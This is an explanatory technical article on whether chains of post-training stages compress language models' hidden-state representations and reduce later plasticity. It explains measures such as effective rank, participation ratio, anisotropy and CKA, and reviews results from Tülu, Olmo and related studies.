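# Representation compression across post-training stages and its effect on later learning and generalisation

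## What a chain of post-training stages is, and what it may do to a model

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, a long run of training to predict the next piece of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and solve problems more reliably, which is called post-training. Post-training now usually happens in a chain of stages, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the weights produced by the previous stage.

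A chain of post-training stages may cause representation compression, in which the vectors the model computes for a text come to vary in fewer directions than before. Some authors call this representation collapse. Ordinary benchmarks can miss it because a model may improve at the task of its latest stage while becoming harder to train on the next one.

### Hidden states as a cloud of points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes one vector per token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and outputs a new vector of the same length, which is a few thousand numbers in a model with eight billion parameters. This new vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. The word "bank" enters the stack as the same vector in every sentence, but after a few layers its hidden state differs between a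 sentence about rivers and one about loans. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers. Run a thousand tokens through the model, mark each as a point on graph paper, and the result is a cloud. A round cloud spreads equally in all directions, while a cigar-shaped one spreads mostly along its length. The covariance matrix records this shape. In two dimensions it is a two-by-two table, with the variance of each number on the diagonal and, in the other two cells, the covariance, which is large when the two numbers rise and fall together. For example:

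$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

This covariance matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 1, which are the variances along the cigar and across it, so nine tenths of the spread lies in a single diagonal direction. Looking at each number separately would not reveal this, because both have variance 5. A real model's matrix has thousands of rows, and compression means that the largest eigenvalues account for a greater share of the total variance. Effective rank and participation ratio each summarise the eigenvalues as one number, a soft count of the directions in use.

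The cloud's distance from the origin also matters. Vectors in a round cloud far from the origin all point in roughly the same direction, like the lines of sight from one observer to a distant flock of birds. This tendency is called anisotropy, and researchers often measure it as the average cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states. Such a cloud has high anisotropy but no compression, and subtracting the mean before measuring removes the anisotropy.

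### The stages, and one public chain

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability of those answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model, and needs no separate reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the correct maths result.

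Safety tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It is defined by its data, and developers can do it with any of these methods, either in a separate stage or mixed into another.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of parameters trained in a stage. It keeps the original weights fixed and learns an addition to each chosen weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. At rank 16, the addition to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix requires training about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million, and it can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

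Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, has published a complete chain for its Tülu models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and ran SFT on 939,344 prompts, about 111,000 of them on safety and on requests that a model should decline. They then ran DPO, again with some safety prompts, and finally RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, such as writing a fixed number of paragraphs. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* lists Tülu 3.1, released in February 2025, below the same SFT and DPO checkpoints. For its RLVR stage, Ai2 used GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The checkpoint from every stage is public, so anyone can run the same texts through the base model and its three successors and compare the clouds.

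Newer chains branch. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reasoning line, Think, that goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and an RL-Zero line that applies RLVR directly to the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the Instruct line, which answers without a reasoning trace, starts its SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. The finished Instruct model has therefore been through four stages, two of them SFT.

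### Three claims in one hypothesis

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, a preprint from May 2026, put forward the hypothesis that excessive concentration of this kind does damage. It contains three claims:

1. Post-training stages compress hidden states.
2. Compression makes later training harder.
3. Compression weakens generalisation outside the training domain, and weakens calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

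Later training may be harder if the next task requires the model to tell examples apart along the short axis of the cigar-shaped cloud. The points hardly differ in that direction, so the signal is weak. Training must then either make large weight changes to stretch the cloud along the short axis, or reuse the long axis and interfere with whatever already depends on it. Liu and colleagues derive this from a linearised model and do not claim that all low-rank structure is harmful. They also limit their conclusion to certain chains of stages, tested on models of one to seven billion parameters.

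Each claim can be true without the others. Stages might flatten only directions that encoded differences in tone or typography, and the next stage of training would then be no harder than before. A model can also become harder to train while its cloud of representations stays the same, for example because its weights have grown too large.

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that effective rank rose through the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3.1. They associate this widening of the cloud with weaker performance on unfamiliar data, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The link is loose, though, because they tested performance on unfamiliar data in a different and smaller model, OLMo-2 1B.

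### Why narrowing can be a good sign

A model that has learned to solve arithmetic word problems should give the same answer whether Anna or Ahmed buys the apples. If its hidden states for the two versions become more similar, its representations lose some variance and the model is better for it. Classifiers show an extreme form of this late in training, called neural collapse, in which representations of examples from the same class cluster tightly while the class centres spread apart.

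Language models show something similar in pretraining. Li and colleagues found that effective rank in the Pythia and OLMo model families fell at the very start, rose for a long stretch and then fell again. In the Pythia models, most of the gain on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during the second fall. They call their findings primarily correlational, but a drop in effective rank is not by itself evidence of damage.

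Small directions can hold a great deal of information even when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions of largest variance in OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on the science questions of SciQ fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6%. Most of what the model needed for these questions therefore lay in the small directions, and a post-training stage that flattened them completely could do real harm.

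### Four things that are easy to confuse

Compression is a property of a model's hidden states on a given set of texts, so researchers can measure it without having the model generate any text. For example, Li and colleagues found that effective rank fell steadily during the RLVR stage of Tülu 3.1.

A model loses output diversity when its answers to the same prompt become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks. The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. They calculated this number from the entropy of a list of eigenvalues, which is also how effective rank is calculated. But their eigenvalues describe how similar the answers are, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model, and not Olmo's hidden states.

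The two measures can move in opposite directions. SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity in the Think line, whereas in Tülu 3.1 it widened the hidden states. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and data differ, but using one measure as a proxy for the other could get the direction of change wrong. Some of the drop in diversity is also harmless, because wrong answers vary and good training removes them. Narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the drop on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, but 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

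Forgetting is a drop in performance on something the model could do before. The 8B model of Lambert and colleagues averaged 93.1 on six safety tests after SFT, 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR, while its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 31.5 to 42.0 and then 43.7. The drop in safety scores looks like mild forgetting, but the DPO data still contained safety prompts, so part of the drop after DPO may be a trade-off that the model learned from the preference pairs.

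Loss of plasticity is a reduced ability to learn something new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of two-way choices, such as cats against houses. They tested each network only on the pair it had just learned, so forgetting old pairs could not explain a drop in its score. The tasks did not get harder, but networks that reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs were doing about as well as a simple linear network, or worse, by the 2,000th pair.

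A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that changing the activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each unit, helped game-playing agents keep more of their ability to learn but did not stop new learning from disrupting the old.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers were concerned about the shape of language models' vectors before modern post-training. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) sampled the hidden states of random words in three pretrained models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, their average cosine similarity would be zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, so even unrelated words had almost parallel vectors there. But after Ethayarajh subtracted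 the similarity between random words, the last layer of GPT-2 was also where the hidden states of the same word differed most between contexts. The vectors shared a strong common direction, and their remaining components varied with context.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, found a narrow cone in another place: the table of word embeddings, which holds one fixed vector per word. Their models used the same table for input and output. With $h$ for the last hidden state and $w_y$ for the vector of word $y$, such a model computes

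$$P(y\mid h)=\frac{\exp(h\cdot w_y)}{\sum_l \exp(h\cdot w_l)}$$

Each training step pulls the vector of the correct word towards $h$ and pushes every other word's vector away from it. Rare words are almost never correct, so training pushes their vectors away from nearly every hidden state. If some direction points away from all the hidden states, the rare words' vectors move along it together. Gao and colleagues proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. A cloud of hidden states that is off-centre can meet this condition even if it is round. When they added a penalty on the similarity between word vectors, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) improved by 2.0 points on WikiText-2, and translation between English and German improved by about one BLEU point in each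 direction.

Later results are less consistent. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) found that the embeddings of BART, a pretrained model with an encoder, did not shrink into a cone during fine-tuning, although embeddings trained from scratch did. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embeddings of six large models and found about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next highest. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) lists studies in which reducing degeneration improved performance and others in which it made no difference or worsened it.

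The link between shape and later learning comes from continual learning, the study of networks that train on one task after another. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network 100 image classes, five at a time, and kept training it on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100. Its stable rank, another count of directions in use, fell during training, which showed that its units had become less varied. Repeatedly resetting a few little-used units preserved more of that variety and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

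Dohare and colleagues judged a comparable study of large language models too expensive to run. Their evidence comes from image classifiers and a simulated walking robot, all trained from random weights, and the pairs experiment ran through thousands of tasks. Post-training takes a far larger, pretrained network through a few stages, and only measurements on language models can show whether the same decline occurs there.

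## How to measure whether hidden states have narrowed

To find out whether a post-training stage has narrowed a model's hidden states, run the same texts through the checkpoints from before and after the stage and compare the two clouds of points. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix a probe corpus, a set of texts that stays the same for every checkpoint.
2. Choose which layers and which tokens to read.
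3. Run each checkpoint on the corpus and store the chosen hidden states.
4. Subtract their mean.
5. Compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues.
6. Summarise the eigenvalues in a few numbers.
7. Compare the change in those numbers with the change that comes from repeating the training with another random seed.

Two teams can follow these steps on the same model and get different results, because the measurement depends on the texts, layers and tokens they choose.

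### Choosing the texts

The measured spread of hidden states depends on the probe corpus. If the corpus is all English prose, for example, a direction that separates Python from French cannot show any spread. Liu and colleagues use 12,000 prompts with fixed responses, balanced across general instructions, mathematics, code, safety and refusals, long chains of reasoning, and factual text. Li and colleagues use sequences from FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages. These corpora could give different results for the same model, since a stage of maths training may change the hidden states on maths problems but barely change those on web pages.

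The variance of hidden states from a mixed corpus includes the distances between domains as well as the spread within each one. If code training pushes the code texts further away from everything else, the largest eigenvalue grows and the variance becomes more concentrated in one direction. This can look like narrowing, although the model now separates code from prose better. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure how accurately a linear classifier predicts a text's domain from its hidden states. A simpler precaution is to compute the eigenvalues for each domain separately as well as for the whole corpus.

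Researchers can record hidden states while the model reads a fixed text or while it writes its own. With a fixed text, called teacher forcing, every checkpoint processes the same tokens, so any difference in hidden states comes from the model. If the checkpoints write their own answers, one that has learned to refuse will write refusals, and its hidden states may narrow simply because the text has become more uniform. Liu and colleagues use fixed texts for their main measurements and sampled answers only to study output diversity.

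Measuring hidden states on fixed texts can miss narrowing, because the finished model might never write anything like those texts. RLVR trains a model on its own attempts at a problem, and a change confined to those attempts may hardly show when the model reads a web page. Researchers can separate changes in the model from changes in the text it writes by having the earlier and later checkpoints each write a set of answers, then running both sets through both models.

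Formatting is part of the input text, so it may affect measurements of hidden states. Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, and these markers may not appear in a base model's training data. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, warn that the chat template may have distorted their comparison of Gemma-2-2B with its instruction-tuned version.

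### Choosing layers and tokens

Li and colleagues represent each text by the hidden state of its last token in the last layer. This vector draws on the whole text, and the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from it. In pretraining, they found the same rises and falls in the intermediate layers, so the last layer was enough to follow the trend. They also found the same pattern with other sample sizes, sequence lengths and datasets.

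That may not hold for post-training, where Liu and colleagues found the strongest narrowing in the middle and late layers. Effective rank also differs greatly between layers of one model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked it through pretraining. Late in the training of Pythia-410M, it was about 128 in the first layer, 204 in an intermediate layer and 2 in the last. In EuroBERT-210M, which reads text in both directions, it was about 197 in the first layer, 7 in the intermediate layer and 119 in the last. The paper computed these ranks after decomposing the activations into a set of learned directions, so they are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. But the differences between layers make an average over them a poor summary, because the last layer of Pythia-410M could lose half its rank and the average would hardly move.

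Reading only the last token gives one vector per text, so the measurement requires many texts. If every prompt ends with the same template marker, the vectors will also be closer together than vectors taken from ordinary words. Reading every token gives far more vectors, but neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and long texts and common words carry the most weight. Liu and colleagues split the tokens into spans, such as the prompt, the early response, the late response and the reasoning. Training on long reasoning might make the hidden states of later reasoning steps more alike without changing those of the prompt.

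### Turning the cloud into a few numbers

Stack the hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$, with $n$ rows for the tokens and $d$ columns for the dimensions. Subtract each column's mean to get $\bar H$. The covariance matrix is then

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\bar H^{\top}\bar H$$

The covariance matrix of the hidden states has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$, and $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th eigenvector. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, but this calculation needs at least 32 bits because rounding errors can be larger than the smallest eigenvalues.

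Two formulas turn the shares into a count of directions:

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)\qquad\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If ten directions share the variance equally and the others have none, both formulas give exactly 10. They differ when the shares are uneven. If one direction holds half the variance and a thousand others split the rest equally, the effective rank is about 63 and the participation ratio is about 4. Effective rank responds to the long tail of small directions, while the participation ratio depends almost entirely on the largest ones, so Liu and colleagues report both. They also divide effective rank by the number of dimensions, $d$, whereas Li and colleagues do not. For the same hidden states in a model with 4,096 dimensions, Liu and colleagues would report 0.5 where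 Li and colleagues would report 2,048.

Top-$k$ variance is the share of total variance in the $k$ largest directions, $p_1+\dots+p_k$. Liu and colleagues use $k$ = 1, 8 and 32. The measure is easy to interpret, but it leaves out the small directions. In Li and colleagues' test, those directions held most of the information OLMo-2 7B needed to answer SciQ questions.

The eigenvalue decay exponent $\alpha$ describes how steeply the eigenvalues fall. In language models they roughly follow a power law, $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$ the hundredth eigenvalue is a hundredth of the first, and with $\alpha=2$ it is a ten-thousandth, so a larger $\alpha$ means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Unlike effective rank, $\alpha$ does not grow with the number of dimensions, which helps when comparing models of different widths. The fitted value depends on the range of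 eigenvalues used, so the range should stay the same across comparisons.

Four small spectra show how the measures behave:

| Eigenvalues | Total variance | Share of largest | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 40% | 3.60 | 3.33 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 70% | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| 40, 3, 2, 1 | 46 | 87% | 1.68 | 1.31 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 9 | 44% | 2.89 | 2.79 |

The spectrum (7, 1, 1, 1) has the same total variance as (4, 3, 2, 1) but concentrates more of it in one direction, so both counts are lower. Raising the first eigenvalue of (4, 3, 2, 1) to 40 lowers them further, although no direction has lost variance. In the last row a direction has disappeared, yet the counts fall much less.

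The measures depend only on each direction's share of the variance, so they do not change if the spread of the hidden states shrinks to a tenth of its size in every direction. A lower value may mean either that small directions shrank or that a large one grew. Reporting the total variance and the eigenvalues distinguishes these cases. Growth in one direction can still affect the model, because most current language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before the next layer processes it. When one component becomes much larger, the others are therefore weaker when they reach that layer.

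### Too few samples and a few huge vectors

After centring, $n$ vectors can vary in at most $n-1$ directions. Five hundred last-token vectors therefore cannot give an effective rank above 499, however many dimensions the model uses. The error sets in long before that limit. For independent samples from a Gaussian cloud whose true participation ratio is $P$, the measured value $\hat P$ is approximately

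$$\frac{1}{\hat P}\approx\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{n}$$

With 500 samples, a set of hidden states with a true ratio of 1,000 has an estimated ratio of about 333, and one with a true ratio of 500 has an estimated ratio of 250. Training that halved the true ratio would therefore seem to have reduced it by only a quarter. With 50,000 samples, the two estimates would be about 980 and 495. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so 50,000 tokens from a hundred texts provide much less information than 50,000 independent samples. A quick check is to repeat the calculation on half of the texts, since a large change in the result means the corpus is too small.

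Very large activations cause a different error. Transformers often give a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, much longer hidden states than the rest. Suppose one token in a thousand has a hidden state 100 times as long as the others, and these long vectors all point the same way. Each has a squared length 10,000 times greater, so together they add about ten times as much variance as all the other vectors combined. One direction then holds about 91% of the total variance, and the participation ratio drops to about 1.2 however varied the other hidden states are. If a training stage slightly shortened the long vectors, the hidden states as a whole would appear to have widened, even if the others hadn't changed.

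Researchers can check whether a few long vectors are making the hidden states look narrow by computing the eigenvalues with and without the longest vectors, and leaving out the first token of each text. Scaling every vector to the same length before centring also works, but it discards any real differences in length.

### When rank and intrinsic dimension disagree

Effective rank counts the straight directions that contain the variance, while intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways of moving from one point to its neighbours. A curved cloud of points can have a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension. For example, beads on a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each bead, but their effective rank may be close to 3 because the coil extends in all three spatial directions.

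Bernas and colleagues compared effective rank with two estimates of intrinsic dimension on pretraining checkpoints of three small models. One estimate, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal when the intrinsic dimension is high. The other uses a graph that links neighbouring points and is more sensitive to curvature. In the intermediate layer of Pythia-410M late in training, effective rank was about 204, the TwoNN estimate was 68 and the graph estimate was 24. Their explanation is that training confines the representations to a comparatively low-dimensional surface, while the variance still spreads over many weak linear directions.

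The paper states that the TwoNN and graph estimates both stay well below effective rank throughout training, but its results show the opposite in some layers. In the last layer of Pythia-410M, effective rank was about 2, while the TwoNN estimate was 12 and the graph estimate was 5. Both estimates also exceeded effective rank in the last layer of SmolLM2-360M and the intermediate layer of EuroBERT-210M. In each of these layers, a single direction explained at least 70% of the variance, much like the spectrum (40, 3, 2, 1). A dominant direction pulls effective rank towards 1, even though neighbouring points can still differ along many directions with less variance.

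This can make a change look much larger on one measure than on the other. Over an early stretch of EuroBERT's training, effective rank in the intermediate layer fell from 164 to 3, while TwoNN fell only from 52 to 24. Both measures indicate narrowing, but someone who saw only effective rank would conclude that the hidden states had almost completely collapsed. None of these checkpoints had been through post-training, so it is an open question how often the two measures diverge there.

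### Comparing directions with cosine similarity and CKA

Average cosine similarity, a measure of anisotropy, can be computed on the raw hidden states (uncentred) or after subtracting their mean (centred). For the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), the uncentred cosine is 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The uncentred cosine is high because the vectors share a large offset, even though they differ from the mean in opposite directions.

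Liu and colleagues report the average cosine with and without centring, but the centred average must be interpreted carefully. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if all $n$ vectors have the same length, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(n-1)$ whatever the shape of the cloud. With many vectors, a round cloud and a long, thin one would both score almost zero. Squaring each cosine before averaging prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. For independent pairs of equally long vectors, the average squared cosine is one divided by the participation ratio, so it gives the same information as that summary of the eigenvalues.

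None of the eigenvalue measures shows what the directions encode. Bernas and colleagues make this point about IsoScore*, a measure of how evenly a cloud of points fills its space, which they simplify to $(\text{participation ratio}-1)/(d-1)$. Two clouds with the same eigenvalues get the same score even if their directions are completely different. Training could therefore rearrange which texts lie near each other without changing any of these numbers.

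CKA (centred kernel alignment) can detect such a rearrangement. For each checkpoint, take the inner product of every pair of centred hidden states and write the results in a table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables of two checkpoints, $s$ and $t$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H^s,H^t)=\frac{\lVert H^{s\top}H^t\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^{s\top}H^s\rVert_F\,\lVert H^{t\top}H^t\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the second cloud is a rotated or uniformly resized copy of the first. Liu and colleagues compare every checkpoint with the base model and with the previous stage.

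Hidden states can narrow while CKA stays high. Suppose their variances along four principal directions are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and training removes only the last direction. The CKA between the states before and after training is 0.98, but effective rank drops from 3.60 to 2.89. CKA stays high because it compares how the points are arranged, and high-variance directions dominate that comparison.

### Similar vectors with different features

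A direct way to compare two checkpoints is to measure the angle between their hidden states for the same token. Chopra (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* with Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model that Google had already instruction-tuned. Chopra trained a separate copy on each of four tasks: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra compared hidden states at layers 7, 13 and 22 before and after training, using 100 held-out examples per task, or 13 for tool calling.

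The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960, which suggests training hardly changed the model. Chopra then passed the same hidden states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder had learned its dictionary from the model before the new training, and Chopra kept it fixed. With a dictionary of 262,144 features, similarity after training on logical inference was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.557 at layer 22. After training on mathematics and on refusals, it was about 0.71 at layer 22.

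A hidden state can change substantially and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with its old value. Suppose that every hidden state has a shared component of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a token-specific component of length 2. If we replace the token-specific component with another of the same length, at right angles to both original components, the new vector has a cosine of $100/104\approx0.96$ with the old one, even though none of the original token-specific component remains.

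The feature similarities, by contrast, probably exaggerate the change. An autoencoder switches a feature on only above a threshold, so a tiny movement of the hidden state can turn features on or off. In a different model, Chen and colleagues found that the change in the autoencoder's reconstruction, measured as squared length, was 1.9 times the actual change in the hidden states after SFT and 3.0 times after reinforcement learning. Chopra's drop to 0.557 also has no comparison with repeated training runs, so part of it may be noise. Both of Chopra's measures describe distance from the starting model, and hidden states can move far from it without narrowing.

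### Comparing the change with run-to-run noise

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds gives different results. Chen and colleagues asked how much of a training stage's apparent effect these differences could explain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, where a model answers a request by naming a program function and its arguments. They ran SFT four times with different seeds, using LoRA for 29 steps each time, and used a fifth SFT checkpoint from an earlier run as an extra test. They also ran DPO with LoRA, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, which updated all the weights for 100 to 300 steps.

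They compared checkpoints by which features were active together, not by effective rank. They ran 500 excerpts from the Pile, a public collection of texts, through every checkpoint and took the last token's hidden state at layers 14 and 22. A sparse autoencoder for the base model turned each hidden state into 50 active features out of 32,768. They paired each layer 14 feature with each layer 22 feature and averaged the product of their activation strengths over the excerpts. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages became the links of a graph. The distance between two checkpoints is the proportion of all the links in either graph that appear in only one.

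The distances between repeated runs of the same training form the null band. A trained checkpoint counts as outside the band if its distance from the base model is greater than the distance between any two of the repeated runs. To repeat the test on a second model, they trained four SFT runs of Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Outside the band |
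|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

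The change from SFT was well outside the range of variation between runs. In Qwen3-1.7B, SFT replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, while two SFT runs differed from each other by about 180. The difference between two seeds is therefore more than half as large as the apparent effect of SFT in a single comparison. The main SFT checkpoint was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between runs, but Chen and colleagues treat this figure as descriptive only, because the six distances between four runs are not independent.

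The number of runs limits how low the p-value can be, however large the effect. If SFT only added noise, the base model and the four trained models would be interchangeable, and each of the five would be equally likely to be the odd one out. Four runs therefore can't give a p-value below 1/5, and $k$ runs can't give one below $1/(k+1)$. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all 20 fell outside the band.

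None of the five base-to-RL comparisons fell outside the range, although the model had clearly learned. Its accuracy on 100 held-out function calls rose from 53% to about 89%, and its hidden states moved a little more than half as far as they did after SFT. Chen and colleagues say the result is a failure to detect narrowing and doesn't show that none occurred.

RL could have a real effect as large as the noise in each run and still leave every checkpoint inside the band. Suppose every RL run replaces the same $c$ links in the same way, which is the effect of RL, and also replaces $u$ links of its own, which is noise. The base model then differs from each run by $c+u$ links, and two runs differ from each other by $2u$. These distances are equal when $c=u$.

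The test also covers only brief RL training of one small model, measured on general text. When Chen and colleagues repeated it on function-calling prompts, the results were too noisy to show a clear effect even from SFT. The study did not test long RLVR training on mathematics.

An apparent, borderline effect of DPO disappeared once every graph was built on the same type of GPU. In an earlier analysis, none, two and then all four of the DPO runs fell outside the band as training grew longer, which suggested a growing effect. But some of those graphs came from different types of GPU, and rebuilding the base model's graph on another type moved it by 0.037, about as much as changing the seed. SFT moved the graph further than DPO in every run at 29 steps, but its learning rate was ten times higher, so the gap may not come from the training objective.

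Without a measurement of the base model, concentration that was already there could be mistaken for an effect of RL. The top 1% of active features at layer 22 received 42.7% of the total link weight in the base model and 42.9% after RL.

To apply the same method to effective rank, one can repeat the training stage with several seeds, compute the effective rank of each resulting model, and check whether the base model's rank lies outside their range. With four repeats, the base model would have the highest of the five ranks one time in five even if training had no effect on rank. Resampling the probe texts estimates the uncertainty due to the choice of texts, but it cannot replace repeated training because every resample uses the same trained model.

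Public post-training chains rarely allow a comparison of repeated runs, since their developers usually release one run of each stage. Chen and colleagues applied their measure to Tülu 3 and found that SFT and DPO changed the graph more than RLVR did, but they treat this as a consistency check because they had no repeated SFT or DPO runs to compare. Li and colleagues' finding of widening during the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3.1 has the same limitation.

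## How to follow a model through a whole chain of stages

Liu and colleagues trained their own chains instead of using public checkpoints, so they could vary the order of the stages and test how well the model learned something new after each one. Their study is the most direct test of the hypothesis that compression builds up along a chain and makes later training harder.

### One chain, measured after every stage

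Liu and colleagues studied five open models: TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They put them through four sequences of stages, which included general SFT, preference optimisation, safety tuning, specialisation in maths or code, and training on long chains of reasoning. They trained with LoRA at rank 16. In a side experiment, they varied the LoRA rank and also trained all the weights of a 1B model to check whether the adapters caused the narrowing.

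At each checkpoint, they first ran the probe corpus of 12,000 texts through the model and computed their hidden-state measures. They then trained the model on a held-out task for a fixed budget and recorded its score, the future-task score, as their measure of plasticity. Because the hidden-state measures are computed first, the result on the future task cannot influence them.

Their most detailed results are for one chain of Qwen2.5-1.5B:

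| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Anisotropy | CKA | Logit entropy | LoRA overlap | Future-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 4.34 | – | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 4.12 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
| Maths SFT | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 3.88 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3.74 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 3.21 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
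| Refresh | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 3.67 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

Effective rank is expressed here as a fraction of the number of dimensions. Logit entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a lower value means more confident predictions. LoRA overlap measures how much a stage's weight changes point in the same directions as those of earlier stages.

From the base model to safety SFT, every measure moves steadily in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and the future-task score drops by 10.3 points. Liu and colleagues then added a refresh stage, a short round of training on general instruction data, which recovered 4.5 of those points and 0.06 of the 0.16 lost in effective rank.

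They also found that compression grew with the number of tokens in a stage. Gains on the stage's own task levelled off before the damage to later learning did. If that holds more widely, the last part of a long stage improves the target skill little but still makes the model harder to train afterwards.

### What the chain can and cannot separate

Over the five checkpoints from base to safety SFT, effective rank has a correlation of 0.99 with future-task score, but the number of completed stages has a correlation of −0.985 with the same score. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily along the chain will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other, so the 0.99 is not strong evidence that rank affects the score. The total number of training tokens would probably correlate with the score almost as strongly as rank does.

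The refresh row is more informative because it breaks the trend. The model has now been through one more stage, but its rank has gone up. A straight line fitted to the five earlier checkpoints gives

$$\text{future-task score}\approx 24.7+63.0\times\text{effective rank}$$

At a rank of 0.64, the line fitted to rank predicts a score of 65.0, close to the actual 65.2. A line fitted to the number of stages predicts 59.0, so the simple idea that each extra stage degrades the model doesn't explain this row.

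The other measures can be put through the same test:

| Predictor | Correlation with score before refresh | Predicted score after refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.993 | 65.0 |
| Anisotropy | −0.998 | 65.6 |
| Logit entropy | 0.996 | 64.8 |
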